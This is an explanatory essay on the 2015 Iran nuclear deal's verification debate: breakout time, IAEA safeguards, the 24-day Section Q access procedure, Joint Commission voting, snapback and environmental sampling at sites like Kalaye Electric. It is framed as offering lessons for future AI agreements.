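# The Iran nuclear deal debate over inspections the public could not assess, and its lessons for AI agreements

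## What did the 2015 deal promise, and who had to judge its inspections?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), commonly called the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, some for up to 25 years, and the other participants agreed to lift economic sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for checking on Iran. It is a UN-linked body whose inspectors watch for states diverting nuclear material to weapons.

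In *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress, Katzman and Kerr (2015) counted the ability to verify Iran's compliance among the key questions of the American debate. Few people in that debate could judge this for themselves, because it took knowledge of inspection law and laboratory science, and some of the relevant papers were confidential. Verification is *technically opaque* when most citizens and legislators lack the expertise or access to judge whether it is good enough. Inspections under an international agreement on AI would probably be technically opaque too.

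### The bargain

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers link hundreds of them in cascades.

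Most power reactors need fuel that is between 3% and 5% uranium-235, and the JCPOA capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. Iran began producing 60% uranium in 2021, after the United States had left the agreement, and that level is closer to weapon grade than it sounds. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67%, about 26 of the 140 remain. At 60%, less than one remains, and at 90%, about a ninth of one. Most of the unwanted atoms are already gone by the time uranium can be used as reactor fuel, so a stock of low-enriched uranium matters even though nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

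The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), in *The Final Deal* (2015), published the full text. Its main limits and monitoring terms were these:

| What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years |
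| No nuclear material at Fordow, where 1,044 centrifuges would stay for other uses | 15 years |
| A procedure for settling disputes over inspectors' access | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. Iran therefore agreed to rebuild its heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapon-grade plutonium, and to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad.

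The uranium limits were based on a calculation of breakout time. Hinderstein (2025), in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks*, defines it as the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so, using the material and machines left to it. She describes the deal's nuclear terms as "built (and sold)" on the concept. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges Iran has, how good they are and how much enriched uranium it can feed into them.

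The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to 3.67%. Uranium makes up about two thirds of the compound by weight, so the stockpile could hold roughly 203 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg was uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235. Even if Iran lost none of its stock in processing, it would have had less than a third of that, and would have had to enrich fresh uranium on a reduced number of centrifuges to make up the rest.

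The Forward, in *State Department Denies ‘Secret Document’ in Iran Deal*, gave an estimate of one year under the restrictions and cited an Associated Press report that this would fall to six months once they were lifted. The AP described this as the time needed to build a bomb, but Hinderstein's definition covers only the material, and a working weapon takes further steps.

In return, the UN Security Council would end seven earlier resolutions against Iran, the EU would drop its restrictions on Iranian oil, banking, shipping and insurance, and the United States would stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions to largely the same sectors. All of this relief would begin only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken a list of first steps.

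The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231 (2015). According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), which does research for the US Congress, the deal formally took effect on "Adoption Day", 18 October 2015, and Iran's parliament had approved it by then. On 16 January 2016, US Secretary of State John Kerry confirmed in *Statement by Secretary Kerry* (2016) that the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps, and American sanctions relief began.

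Resolution 2231 also created a mechanism called snapback. If a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return. Resolution 2231's provisions would expire ten years after Adoption Day, in October 2025, unless a participant triggered snapback first.

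### What inspectors could see

The IAEA is not a party to the JCPOA. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) explains that much of the agency's work under the deal continued what it had long done in Iran. Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1974. Under such an agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, compare their results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras in place. By 2013 this work in Iran cost about €12 million a year, more than in any other country except Japan, and laboratories had analysed several thousand samples from the field.

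At a declared site, inspectors have a baseline against which they can detect missing material or a broken seal. The JCPOA also gave them daily access to buildings at Natanz and instruments that measure enrichment continuously. Hibbs and Persbo thought it unlikely that Iran could divert material from these plants unnoticed. The IAEA had designed its methods for much larger facilities, and at plants as small as Iran's, covert diversion would take many years, if not decades.

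A safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a country, but as Katzman and Kerr point out, inspectors can in practice visit only what the government has declared. Iraq used this gap to set up a secret weapons infrastructure, and in the 1990s the IAEA's members responded with a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states join voluntarily. A state that accepts it must also report on work that involves no nuclear material, such as enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge components. Inspectors can ask to visit any location on 24 hours' notice, and in some cases can see more of a declared site on two hours' notice. Iran signed a protocol in late 2003 and stopped applying it in early 2006. Under the JCPOA, it agreed to apply the protocol again provisionally and to seek ratification in 2023.

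Even with the protocol, inspectors can't visit an undeclared site until someone finds it. Hibbs and Persbo thought a country like Iran was more likely to cheat through a separate, hidden fuel cycle, and warned that inspectors might miss some forbidden activities without reliable intelligence. Once inspectors have a location, they still need access, and the host may object that the site is a military base with secrets to protect. The JCPOA therefore set a 24-day limit for resolving such disputes.

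Some weapons work uses no nuclear material, and IAEA member states dispute the agency's authority over it. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, said it had no all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weapons. The JCPOA prohibited some of this work, which clarified the legal position but not the practical one.

Experts in 2015 judged the two sorts of site differently. A study group at the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, judged that access to known sites met the standard the group had published that June. It also warned that critical aspects of the agreement might fall short, and recommended clarifications, many of them before Congress voted.

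### How much verification is enough

No inspection scheme can prove that a country of Iran's size has no hidden workshop. American governments have usually applied a less demanding test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

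The Reagan administration relied on this test in its campaign for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set it out in a speech to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987. A copy is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

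Nitze reasoned that the purpose of a treaty was to limit an adversary's military capabilities. Verification was therefore good enough if the other side could not exceed the limits "in any militarily significant way" without the United States finding out early enough to respond. He conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only "anytime, anywhere" inspections with no right of refusal offered any hope of a guarantee against that, and the administration did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory. But he argued that a hidden missile would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain its bases without the United States noticing. A force without testing, training and maintenance would not stay militarily significant.

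Critics were not satisfied. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported a Senate hearing at which the Republican Jesse Helms cited classified Defense Intelligence Agency figures showing that the Soviets could have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they admitted to. Nitze agreed that the agencies' estimates varied, but said the Soviet number was generally within their range. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the other half of the test in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*. It argued that Washington had detected Soviet violations of earlier agreements but had done little about them, so the Soviets had kept their gains. This seems the stronger objection, because detecting a violation early doesn't help if the government won't act on it.

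Both sides of these debates often exaggerated. In *Verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the physicist Allan Krass complained of enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car licence plates and of alarmists who invented bizarre ways to cheat. The institute wrote in its preface that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

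For Iran, the natural measure of "in time" was breakout time, the time it would need to make the material for a bomb. If that was a year, then within that year inspectors had to notice the work, governments had to agree on what the inspectors had found, and a response had to take effect. This reasoning works for plants the inspectors know about, but nobody outside Iran could say when the year had started at a secret plant.

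Nitze's argument also applies only in part to the JCPOA. A missile force needs flight tests and crews, while some steps towards a bomb need only a small building. The INF inspections were also mutual, so Nitze limited the access he asked for in order to protect American bases. Under the JCPOA only Iran had to admit inspectors, so the negotiators of 2015 did not have that reason to settle for less access, but they were limited by what Iran would agree to.

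The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes gathering the data from judging, "at the political level", whether a party is complying. The IAEA gathered the data in Iran, and Congress wanted a say in the US judgement of whether Iran was complying.

### What Congress had to decide

President Obama did not submit the JCPOA to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required approval by two thirds of the senators voting. Congress instead gained a say through the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which became law on 22 May, while negotiations continued.

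The president had to send Congress the full text of any agreement within five days, with all annexes and any side agreements, and a certification that it met American non-proliferation objectives. He also had to include a report by the Secretary of State on how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. The Secretary had to assume that Iran would use every means of concealment that the agreement did not expressly prohibit, and had to assess whether the IAEA had the access, money, staff and authority it needed. The main report would be unclassified, but the law also required a classified annex, so voters could not read part of the evidence sent to their legislators.

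The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 19 July 2015. Because it arrived in midsummer, the law gave Congress 60 days to review it. *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) gives 17 September as the last day of that period. Until then, the president could not waive the sanctions that Congress had written into law.

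Some members of Congress denied that the review period had started. The U.S. House of Representatives complained in a resolution that the administration had not sent Congress two arrangements between Iran and the IAEA, one on Iran's suspected past weapons work and the other on Parchin, a military site.

To stop sanctions relief, opponents had to do the following:

1. Pass a joint resolution of disapproval in both chambers by 17 September. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members had to agree to end debate before a final vote could take place.
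2. Wait up to 12 days for the president to sign or veto it.
3. Override a veto within ten days by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which meant 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody voted.

Sanctions relief could go ahead if Congress did nothing, and Congress never enacted a resolution of disapproval. Reagan had needed 67 senators to support the INF Treaty in 1988, whereas Obama needed only 34 to sustain a veto, or 41 to prevent a final vote. He could therefore preserve the deal without persuading a majority in either chamber that the inspections would work.

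After that, the act required the president to certify every 90 days, among other things, that Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the agreement. If the president did not, Congress could fast-track a bill to restore the sanctions.

### Three kinds of claim, and what legitimacy means

A reader could check some of what legislators and voters heard about the deal against its published text. For example, the 300 kg limit on Iran's uranium stock is in paragraph 7.

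Only experts could check some of the other claims. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, told senators in July 2015 that environmental sampling, the laboratory analysis of particles from surfaces and soil, could find microscopic traces of nuclear material even after attempts to remove them. A senator could understand this claim and still be unable to tell whether it was true of a particular building.

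A third kind of claim rested on secret evidence. Ynetnews reported that US intelligence officials were confident they could verify Iran's compliance and had given Congress their reasons in a classified assessment. It also mentioned the officials' past misjudgements about weapons of mass destruction. Voters could not read the assessment, so they had to weigh the officials' word against those misjudgements.

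In a speech, "the inspectors would catch them" combines a claim about access rights, which are in the deal's text, with claims about laboratory methods and what the intelligence agencies could see. A person who has checked only the access rights may be more confident in the whole statement than they should be.

Both sides offered endorsements from people the public might trust on questions it could not check itself. A White House booklet on the deal included newspaper editorials sorted by state, a letter from more than 100 ambassadors and another from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. Such endorsements can help a reader, but only to the extent that the endorsers know more about inspections than the reader does. Bishops, for example, may not know more than the reader about the chemistry of uranium traces.

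All this matters for the deal's political legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept it as binding, including those who would have voted against it. Legitimacy is easy to confuse with popularity, which is whether people do accept the deal, and which polls can measure. A majority may support an inspection scheme only because they like the president who signed it, or reject a sound one because they misunderstand its terms.

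Voters can't check the technical work of verification themselves, for example by taking samples at Natanz, so a good reason for them to trust it would have to be a reason to trust the people who do the checking. That could be evidence that these people have the necessary skill and access, or the knowledge that informed opponents of the deal have seen the same material and had the chance to object.

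## How quickly could inspectors enter an undeclared site?

If Iran did not object, inspectors could be inside an undeclared site about a day after they asked. If it did object, the JCPOA allowed up to 24 days to settle the matter. If Iran still refused access after that, it would be in breach, but nobody could force it to let inspectors in. The other participants could only start a process that ended in sanctions.

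During the debate over the deal in the summer of 2015, claims about how long inspectors would have to wait ranged from 24 hours to more than three months. Readers can check these figures against the published text, which sets out the rules mostly in five paragraphs of its first annex, known as Section Q. Even so, some of the senators who debated those paragraphs misreported them.

### The procedure in Section Q

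Section Q covers places that Iran has not declared to the IAEA. In the text that USIP published, it begins with paragraph 74, which limits requests for access. Inspectors had to make their requests in good faith, keep them to the minimum necessary, and not aim to interfere with Iran's military or other national security activities. The IAEA could still ask to enter a military base to resolve a concern about nuclear work there, though Iran could cite the paragraph in its objections. In *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, an analysis for an Israeli think tank, Alterman interpreted the process as excluding inspectors from any site that Iran called military, but paragraph 74 doesn't go that far.

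The procedure had five steps:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a location and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the IAEA may request access. It must give its reasons in writing and make "relevant information" available to Iran.
3. Iran may propose another way of resolving the concern, which the IAEA must consider promptly.
4. If the two sides have not reached a satisfactory arrangement within 14 days of the request, Iran consults the Joint Commission, a body made up of the JCPOA's participants. If Iran and the IAEA still cannot agree, the commission advises on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight. It has seven days for the consultation and the vote together.
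5. Iran carries out those means within three more days.

If the IAEA requests access on 1 March, it and Iran have 14 days, until 15 March, to settle the matter themselves. If they can't, the commission has seven days, until 22 March, to decide what Iran must do. If it calls for a visit, Iran must let inspectors in within three days, by 25 March at the latest.

*Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites*, a critique by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commission's decision "need not be to give the IAEA access". The commission could call for something else instead. The date could also slip if the IAEA accepted one of Iran's alternatives and later found that it had not answered the question, because the matter would go to the commission only then, perhaps well after 15 March. Iran could not impose this delay, because the IAEA had to accept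 the alternative first.

The deal's 24-day limit was stricter than the IAEA's existing rules, even though it sounds slow. Under those, if a state refused access, the agency's director general could call for a special inspection. Katzman and Kerr explained that this could require approval from the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, and that the rules set no time frame for resolving a dispute.

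### Counting the votes

The seven countries in the deal and the European Union each had one vote on the Joint Commission. *Annex IV*, in the copy held by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the commission's rules. Most decisions needed consensus, so Iran could usually block them on its own. But five of the eight votes were enough to settle a dispute over access, and there was no quorum.

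The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU together have the five votes needed on the deal's Joint Commission, so they could approve an inspection even if Russia, China and Iran all voted against it or stayed away from the meeting.

According to Alterman, Western governments wanted the five-vote rule so that Russia and China could not block an inspection on their own. On 15 July, the day after the negotiators finished, a member of the House of Representatives wrongly told colleagues that a decision in the inspectors' favour was "going to require the assent of Russia and China" (Vote Smart, *Iran's Nuclear Deal*, 2015).

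However, the Western members could not lose a single vote, because the rule counted only votes in favour and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. If Germany alone abstained, the other four Western votes would not be enough. Some critics, including Senator Chuck Schumer, feared that European governments would hesitate once their companies had business in Iran. The House member could accurately have said that the United States needed either all of its European partners or help from Russia or China.

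Only the IAEA, not a government, could start this process, by making a request. Alterman thought people debating the deal had given too little attention to the risk that a future director general would be reluctant to ask. He noted that the United States paid more than 25% of the agency's 2016 budget and could threaten to withhold the money, but doubted such pressure would be simple to use.

The public would have seen little of a dispute, because the commission's work was confidential unless its members decided otherwise. American voters might not have known that the IAEA had asked to visit a site, even though Iran would have received the agency's reasons in writing.

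### What followed a refusal

Suppose Iran still keeps the inspectors out on 25 March. Any other participant could then complain under paragraph 36 of the main text, which covered alleged breaches of every kind. If it complained the same day and each stage took its full time, the dispute would run as follows:

| Date | Days since the request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 24 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the issue |
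| 9 April | 39 | Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once take up the issue for 15 days |
| 24 April | 54 | The Joint Commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion |
| 29 April | 59 | The complaining participant may stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both |
| 29 May | 89 | The earlier UN sanctions return, unless the Council has voted to keep them off |

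The advisory board would have three members, one from each side of the dispute and one independent, and its opinion would not be binding. The commission and the ministers could each extend their 15-day stage only by consensus, so Iran could not prolong either stage without the complaining government's agreement.

Members of Congress also misjudged Russia's and China's part in the last stage, snapback. A veto by either country would have restored the sanctions instead of preventing them. Both countries accepted this, and the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records a unanimous vote. In a speech that Vote Smart recorded, a House member dismissed snapback because "we are going to rely on China and Russia" to agree. It was more reasonable to doubt enforcement, because Russia and China could restore sanctions on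 paper and then apply them half-heartedly. The restored sanctions would also not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided the contracts complied with the deal.

Snapback was a severe penalty for a refused visit. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that inspectors would avoid following up weak leads if the only remedy for a refusal was to end the whole agreement: "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed." Paragraph 36 did allow a milder remedy, because a complaining participant could stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The United States could, for instance, have brought back some of its own sanctions. But Iran had stated that it would treat even a partial return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. The milder remedy might therefore have ended the deal too, so the think tank's worry seems justified.

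A government in a hurry could bypass Section Q because, as Alterman observed, the JCPOA did not require a participant to seek an inspection before complaining that Iran was in breach. If it complained on 1 March, it could act on 5 April, and UN sanctions could return on 5 May. But it would be accusing Iran without the evidence that an inspection might have supplied.

A complaining participant could not also bypass the dispute process in paragraph 36, because its notification to the Security Council had to describe its efforts to exhaust that process. This was still disputed ten years later, when a letter in the records of the United Nations (2025) argued that snapback had to start with a participant referring the issue, before any notification to the Council.

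### 24 hours, 24 days or three months

The 24-hour figure is the notice period in the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA inspect "any location specified by the Agency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Section Q was "without prejudice" to the protocol, so the IAEA kept this right in Iran. On this reading, 24 days was the maximum for disputes, and most visits would happen much sooner.

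The text supports that reading, but 24 hours is the minimum notice the IAEA must give, not a deadline for the host to grant access. According to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US government's nuclear security agency, the IAEA must give the state a chance to clarify matters or answer questions. It must also arrange managed access on request, meaning a visit under conditions that protect the host's secrets. An IAEA leaflet (2023) describes visits to places outside a state's declared nuclear activities as being for collecting environmental samples, which is narrower than a general right to search. The 24-hour figure therefore fairly describes a visit to a cooperative state, but the critics were worried that Iran would not cooperate.

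Most of the argument in Congress was about the 24 days that the access procedure could take. On 22 July Cornyn (2015), in *Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, called the procedure a "Rube Goldberg sort of contraption" that let Iran stall inspectors for up to 24 days. In the same Senate debate, Thom Tillis compared it to police officers writing to a suspected criminal weeks before searching his house. Tillis said the procedure was there "in plain English", although he had told the Senate that he had so far read only a summary. John Barrasso said the Joint Commission had 17 days, when it had seven. His figure would have made the whole procedure 34 days long, but he still gave the total as 24.

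The administration did not dispute the 24-day figure. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told Fox News on 19 July that inspectors would find evidence of nuclear activity even if the process took all 24 days (The Washington Times, 2015). Whether he was right is a question of laboratory science. The figure itself is correct if the count starts with the IAEA's request and Iran objects at every stage but then obeys the commission.

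Some critics also counted the stages that followed a refusal. Senator Dan Coats said in the same debate that the true figure was 54 days, and urged colleagues to "read sections 78 to 82" of the agreement. Only paragraph 78 sets time limits for access. The next four deal with centrifuge parts, other ways of separating uranium and research on nuclear explosives. The Bipartisan Policy Center found the other 30 days in paragraph 36, and the commission's last five days bring the total to 59. Iran had no right to these extra days, which were the time it could remain in breach before another participant could act against it.

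Fradkin and Libby gave the longest estimate in *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?* (Wall Street Journal, 21 July), arguing that Iran could hold off inspectors for "likely three or more" months. The deal's text supports some of their points better than others.

Their best point was that the 24 days started only when the IAEA formally requested access. It first had to ask Iran for an explanation, and Iran had no deadline for giving one. Iran could delay by saying it needed to assemble experts, asking what had prompted the question, or answering in instalments. Meanwhile, it would know which site interested the inspectors. Fradkin and Libby added that the agreement did not specify who would judge whether Iran's explanation was good enough.

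The agreement set no deadline for Iran to answer the IAEA's concerns, but the agency could still limit delay. Paragraph 76 calls them "the IAEA's concerns", so the natural reading is that the agency decides whether Iran has resolved them. It could give Iran a week to reply, conclude from silence or evasion that the concerns remained, and request access. Alterman also cited the participants' promise to carry out the agreement in good faith. Taking ten years to answer would clearly break that promise, but a few weeks of plausible excuses would be harder to condemn, so the promise helped only a little against delay.

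Fradkin and Libby next argued that the commission could only "advise" on what Iran should do, and that Iran could claim advising was different from deciding. They read the final three days as starting only once Iran and the IAEA had agreed on the means. The first point has some merit, since "advise" is an odd word for a binding ruling. Yet the commission's own rules provide for access disputes to be "decided" by five of its members' votes, and paragraph 78 requires Iran to implement the necessary means within three days after the commission's seven-day period. The vote would serve no purpose if Iran still had to agree at that stage.

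The article's arithmetic is weaker. Fradkin and Libby counted "63 or even 78 days", plus the open-ended periods, before a disappointed government could go to the Security Council. The limits in the text add up to 59 days. The article does not show its calculation, but both totals can be reproduced by giving the commission two periods of seven days, leaving out Iran's last three days and adding the dispute process. Paragraph 78 allows seven days for consultation and action together. The 78-day total also counts the ministers' 15 days and the advisory board's 15 days consecutively, though under paragraph 36 they run in parallel. Fradkin and Libby correctly pointed out one more gap, that nothing set a date for choosing the advisory board's independent member.

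So three months was possible, but only if the IAEA let the preliminary questions drag on or Iran defied the commission. The agency had reasons to be patient, since a formal request could lead to a confrontation that ended the agreement. If Iran was obstructive, a realistic estimate is 24 days plus however long the IAEA was willing to spend on correspondence, which nobody could have known in 2015.

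### "Anytime, anywhere"

Critics compared these delays with a promise they thought the administration had made. On 20 April 2015, during the negotiations, Moniz said, "We expect to have anywhere, anytime access." Cornyn quoted him to the Senate in July, and Alterman cites a Bloomberg article from the day of Moniz's statement, headlined "Inspectors Need Full Access in Iran Nuclear Deal, Moniz Says". The House member in the Vote Smart record attributed a similar promise, also made in April, to Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser.

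Opponents noticed the difference immediately. On 14 July, the day the negotiators announced the deal, Babin (2015) told the House in *Iran Deal* that it contained no such requirement. Five days later, Secretary of State John Kerry appeared on Fox News with Moniz. "I never in four years had discussions about anytime, anywhere," he said, according to The Washington Times. He added that no country was subject to such inspections and that there was "no such standard in arms control".

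Kerry's and Moniz's statements could both have been true, since Kerry was describing what the negotiators had discussed and Moniz had described what he expected to get. But Moniz had taken part in the negotiations, and if nobody there was seeking this kind of access, he had given the public a wrong idea of the likely outcome. Kerry's denial did not explain why. Cornyn asked whether such inspections had ever been "on the table" and, if not, why the administration had told people they were.

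Full "anytime, anywhere" access would have let inspectors enter any building in Iran, including a missile base or a private house, without notice or explanation, and Iran would have had no right to object. Kerry was right that this was not a normal standard in arms control. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze had rejected the same idea for the INF Treaty. The nearest precedent was Iraq. The UN Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access there in 1991, after Iraq had lost a war, but Iraqi officials still obstructed the inspectors.

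A right to enter undeclared sites without notice would have let inspectors arrive before Iran knew which site they suspected, and they would not have had to share information about their suspicions. The Bipartisan Policy Center feared that intelligence services would withhold tips from the IAEA if Iran might see them. Paragraph 76 required the agency to hand over only "relevant information", not everything it had, but a cautious intelligence service might still have withheld tips.

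A right to immediate access would not have prevented Iran from refusing entry. IAEA inspectors are unarmed, and a guard at the gate could still have turned them away. Iran would then have been in breach on the first day instead of after the 24 days the deal allowed, but the other governments would still have had to decide whether to end the agreement over it.

Barrasso quoted Obama as describing the access in the final deal as "where necessary, when necessary", and asked who would decide what was necessary. Under Section Q, the IAEA decided whether to request access, and if Iran objected, five members of the Joint Commission decided what Iran had to do. This procedure was harder to remember than "anytime, anywhere", and opponents kept using the older phrase as their test. In the Congressional Record (2015) for 11 September, near the end of the review period, a House member complained that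 the administration had "collapsed on the issue of verification" and that the deal lacked "anywhere, anytime inspections".

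## Could Iran have hidden forbidden work in 24 days?

Critics of the 24-day limit worried that Iran might remove evidence of forbidden work from a site while inspectors waited to get in. Whether it could have done so depended on the kind of work. A plant with thousands of centrifuges would almost certainly have left traces of uranium. A small workshop that made centrifuge parts and never handled uranium might have left nothing for inspectors to find. Experts disagreed most about small sites that did handle uranium.

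The administration's main answer to the critics was environmental sampling. Officials cited a 2003 case and Energy Department experiments to show that it worked even after a clean-up. The 2003 case was public, but the administration released very little about the experiments.

### From a swipe to a result

Work with uranium gives off dust and vapour, and some of it settles on nearby surfaces. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, describes how inspectors look for it (Rauf, in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*):

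1. Inspectors wipe walls, floors, cracks, machinery and drains with small squares of fabric. A kit holds six sterile swipes in a sterile bag, and inspectors fill at least three or four bags at each location.
2. They put the used swipes back in their bags and seal them on the spot.
3. At the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, staff open the bags in a sterile room, put the swipes in new ones and label them only with numbers.
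4. The IAEA analyses one set of swipes and sends two or three more to outside laboratories, which it picks at random from a network of 18 in nine countries.
5. All the laboratories must agree before the agency reports that it has found uranium or plutonium, or that it has found none.

The numbers keep analysts from knowing which country a sample came from. Using several laboratories protects against a mistake or bias at any one of them. One of the most advanced belongs to the US Air Force, and Iran would hardly have accepted its results alone.

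The laboratories can detect a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of nuclear material. A nanogram of uranium metal is a speck about 5 micrometres across, at most a tenth the width of a human hair, but it contains about 2.5 trillion atoms. That is plenty for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238.

A share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7% means somebody enriched the uranium. A lower share also points to enrichment somewhere, because centrifuges leave behind waste with less uranium-235 than the uranium fed into them. Another isotope, uranium-236, hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors. Natural uranium is harder to interpret because ordinary soil contains some, so analysts also examine a particle's shape and chemistry for signs of processing.

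A particle doesn't show who did the work, and it may not show when. It may also have come from somewhere else. Rauf warns that inspectors can carry traces on clothes they wore at an earlier inspection in another country, which is rare but has happened. A state can also blame contaminated equipment, though the IAEA can test that claim by comparing the particles with others from the equipment's place of origin.

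Rauf concluded that no state could "confidently" erase all signs of nuclear material from a place where it had used it, and Moniz made the same claim. A state could lack that confidence even if inspectors often failed to find anything. If a clean-up worked four times out of five, a cautious government might not risk it, but inspectors would still find nothing at most of the cleaned sites they visited.

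### Kalaye Electric, 2003

Supporters and critics of the deal both cited Kalaye Electric, a site in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges and enriched a little uranium. The IAEA asked for access in February 2003. Iran kept inspectors away while it removed the equipment and renovated the building. Inspectors could not take samples until about six months after the request, and laboratories found enriched uranium in them.

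Kerry and Moniz presented this in a Washington Post article as a good example of what sampling could do. The argument was that if Iran could not clean a building in six months, it could not do so in 24 days. The Tower, an online magazine, quoted their account to dispute it.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA who had overseen inspections in Iran, drew a different lesson from the case. He told The New York Times, in *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015), that the renovated parts of the building had no trace of enrichment, and that the uranium turned up in parts Iran had not renovated. David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq who ran the Institute for Science and International Security, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015) that the sample that gave Iran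 away came from a ventilation duct it had failed to replace. He called this "an oversight in sanitization".

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which weaken the comparison between six months and 24 days. Iran had failed because it overlooked a duct, and more time would not have helped unless it noticed the duct. A crew with a list of everything to replace might do better in three weeks than an unprepared crew did in six months. Heinonen expected Iran to have such plans ready if it cheated again.

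But the inspectors' success at Kalaye wasn't just luck. Iran has to clean every duct, drain and crack in a building, while inspectors need to find only one surface it missed. People are likely to make mistakes at a task like that, but one case can't show how often. Heinonen also recalled "a couple of cases in 2003" in which inspectors found no enriched uranium in places where it should have been. If Iran ever cleaned up a site that nobody suspected, the record would not include it.

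A fact sheet from the Israel Project, an advocacy group, wrongly claimed that Iran had delayed inspectors at Kalaye for two weeks and "completely scrubbed" the site (Washington Examiner, *Former Nuclear Inspector*). Iran delayed them for months, and the IAEA found uranium there.

Albright described a more drastic clean-up at Lavizan-Shian, a site suspected of housing a military nuclear programme in the 1990s. Starting in late 2003, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away the earth. Inspectors later found no nuclear material there, and Iran refused to let them examine the rubble. Iran had many months for this work and probably could not have finished it in 24 days. Demolition is also hard to hide from satellites, so it would confirm suspicions even if it destroyed the evidence.

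### The uranium particles of 2020

Iran later kept inspectors out of two more undeclared sites, this time for seven months. The inspectors were let in in August and September 2020, and laboratories found uranium in their samples, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters (The Algemeiner, *IAEA Found Uranium Traces at Two Sites Iran Barred It From*). Both sites had probably been inactive for nearly two decades. Two of the sources said the uranium was not enriched, but Iran still had to account for it.

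Two of the diplomats said Iran told the IAEA that contaminated equipment from another site had left the traces. The IAEA checked, and the particles did not match. The public had to rely on the diplomats' account because the agency kept its full findings secret and gave the details to only a few countries.

The sites were Varamin and Marivan. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, samples from both, and from a third site called Turquzabad, indicated processed uranium. The IAEA assessed that Varamin had been a pilot-scale plant for uranium conversion, a chemical step before enrichment. It judged the evidence from Marivan to be consistent with explosive experiments behind protective shielding. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) quotes both assessments.

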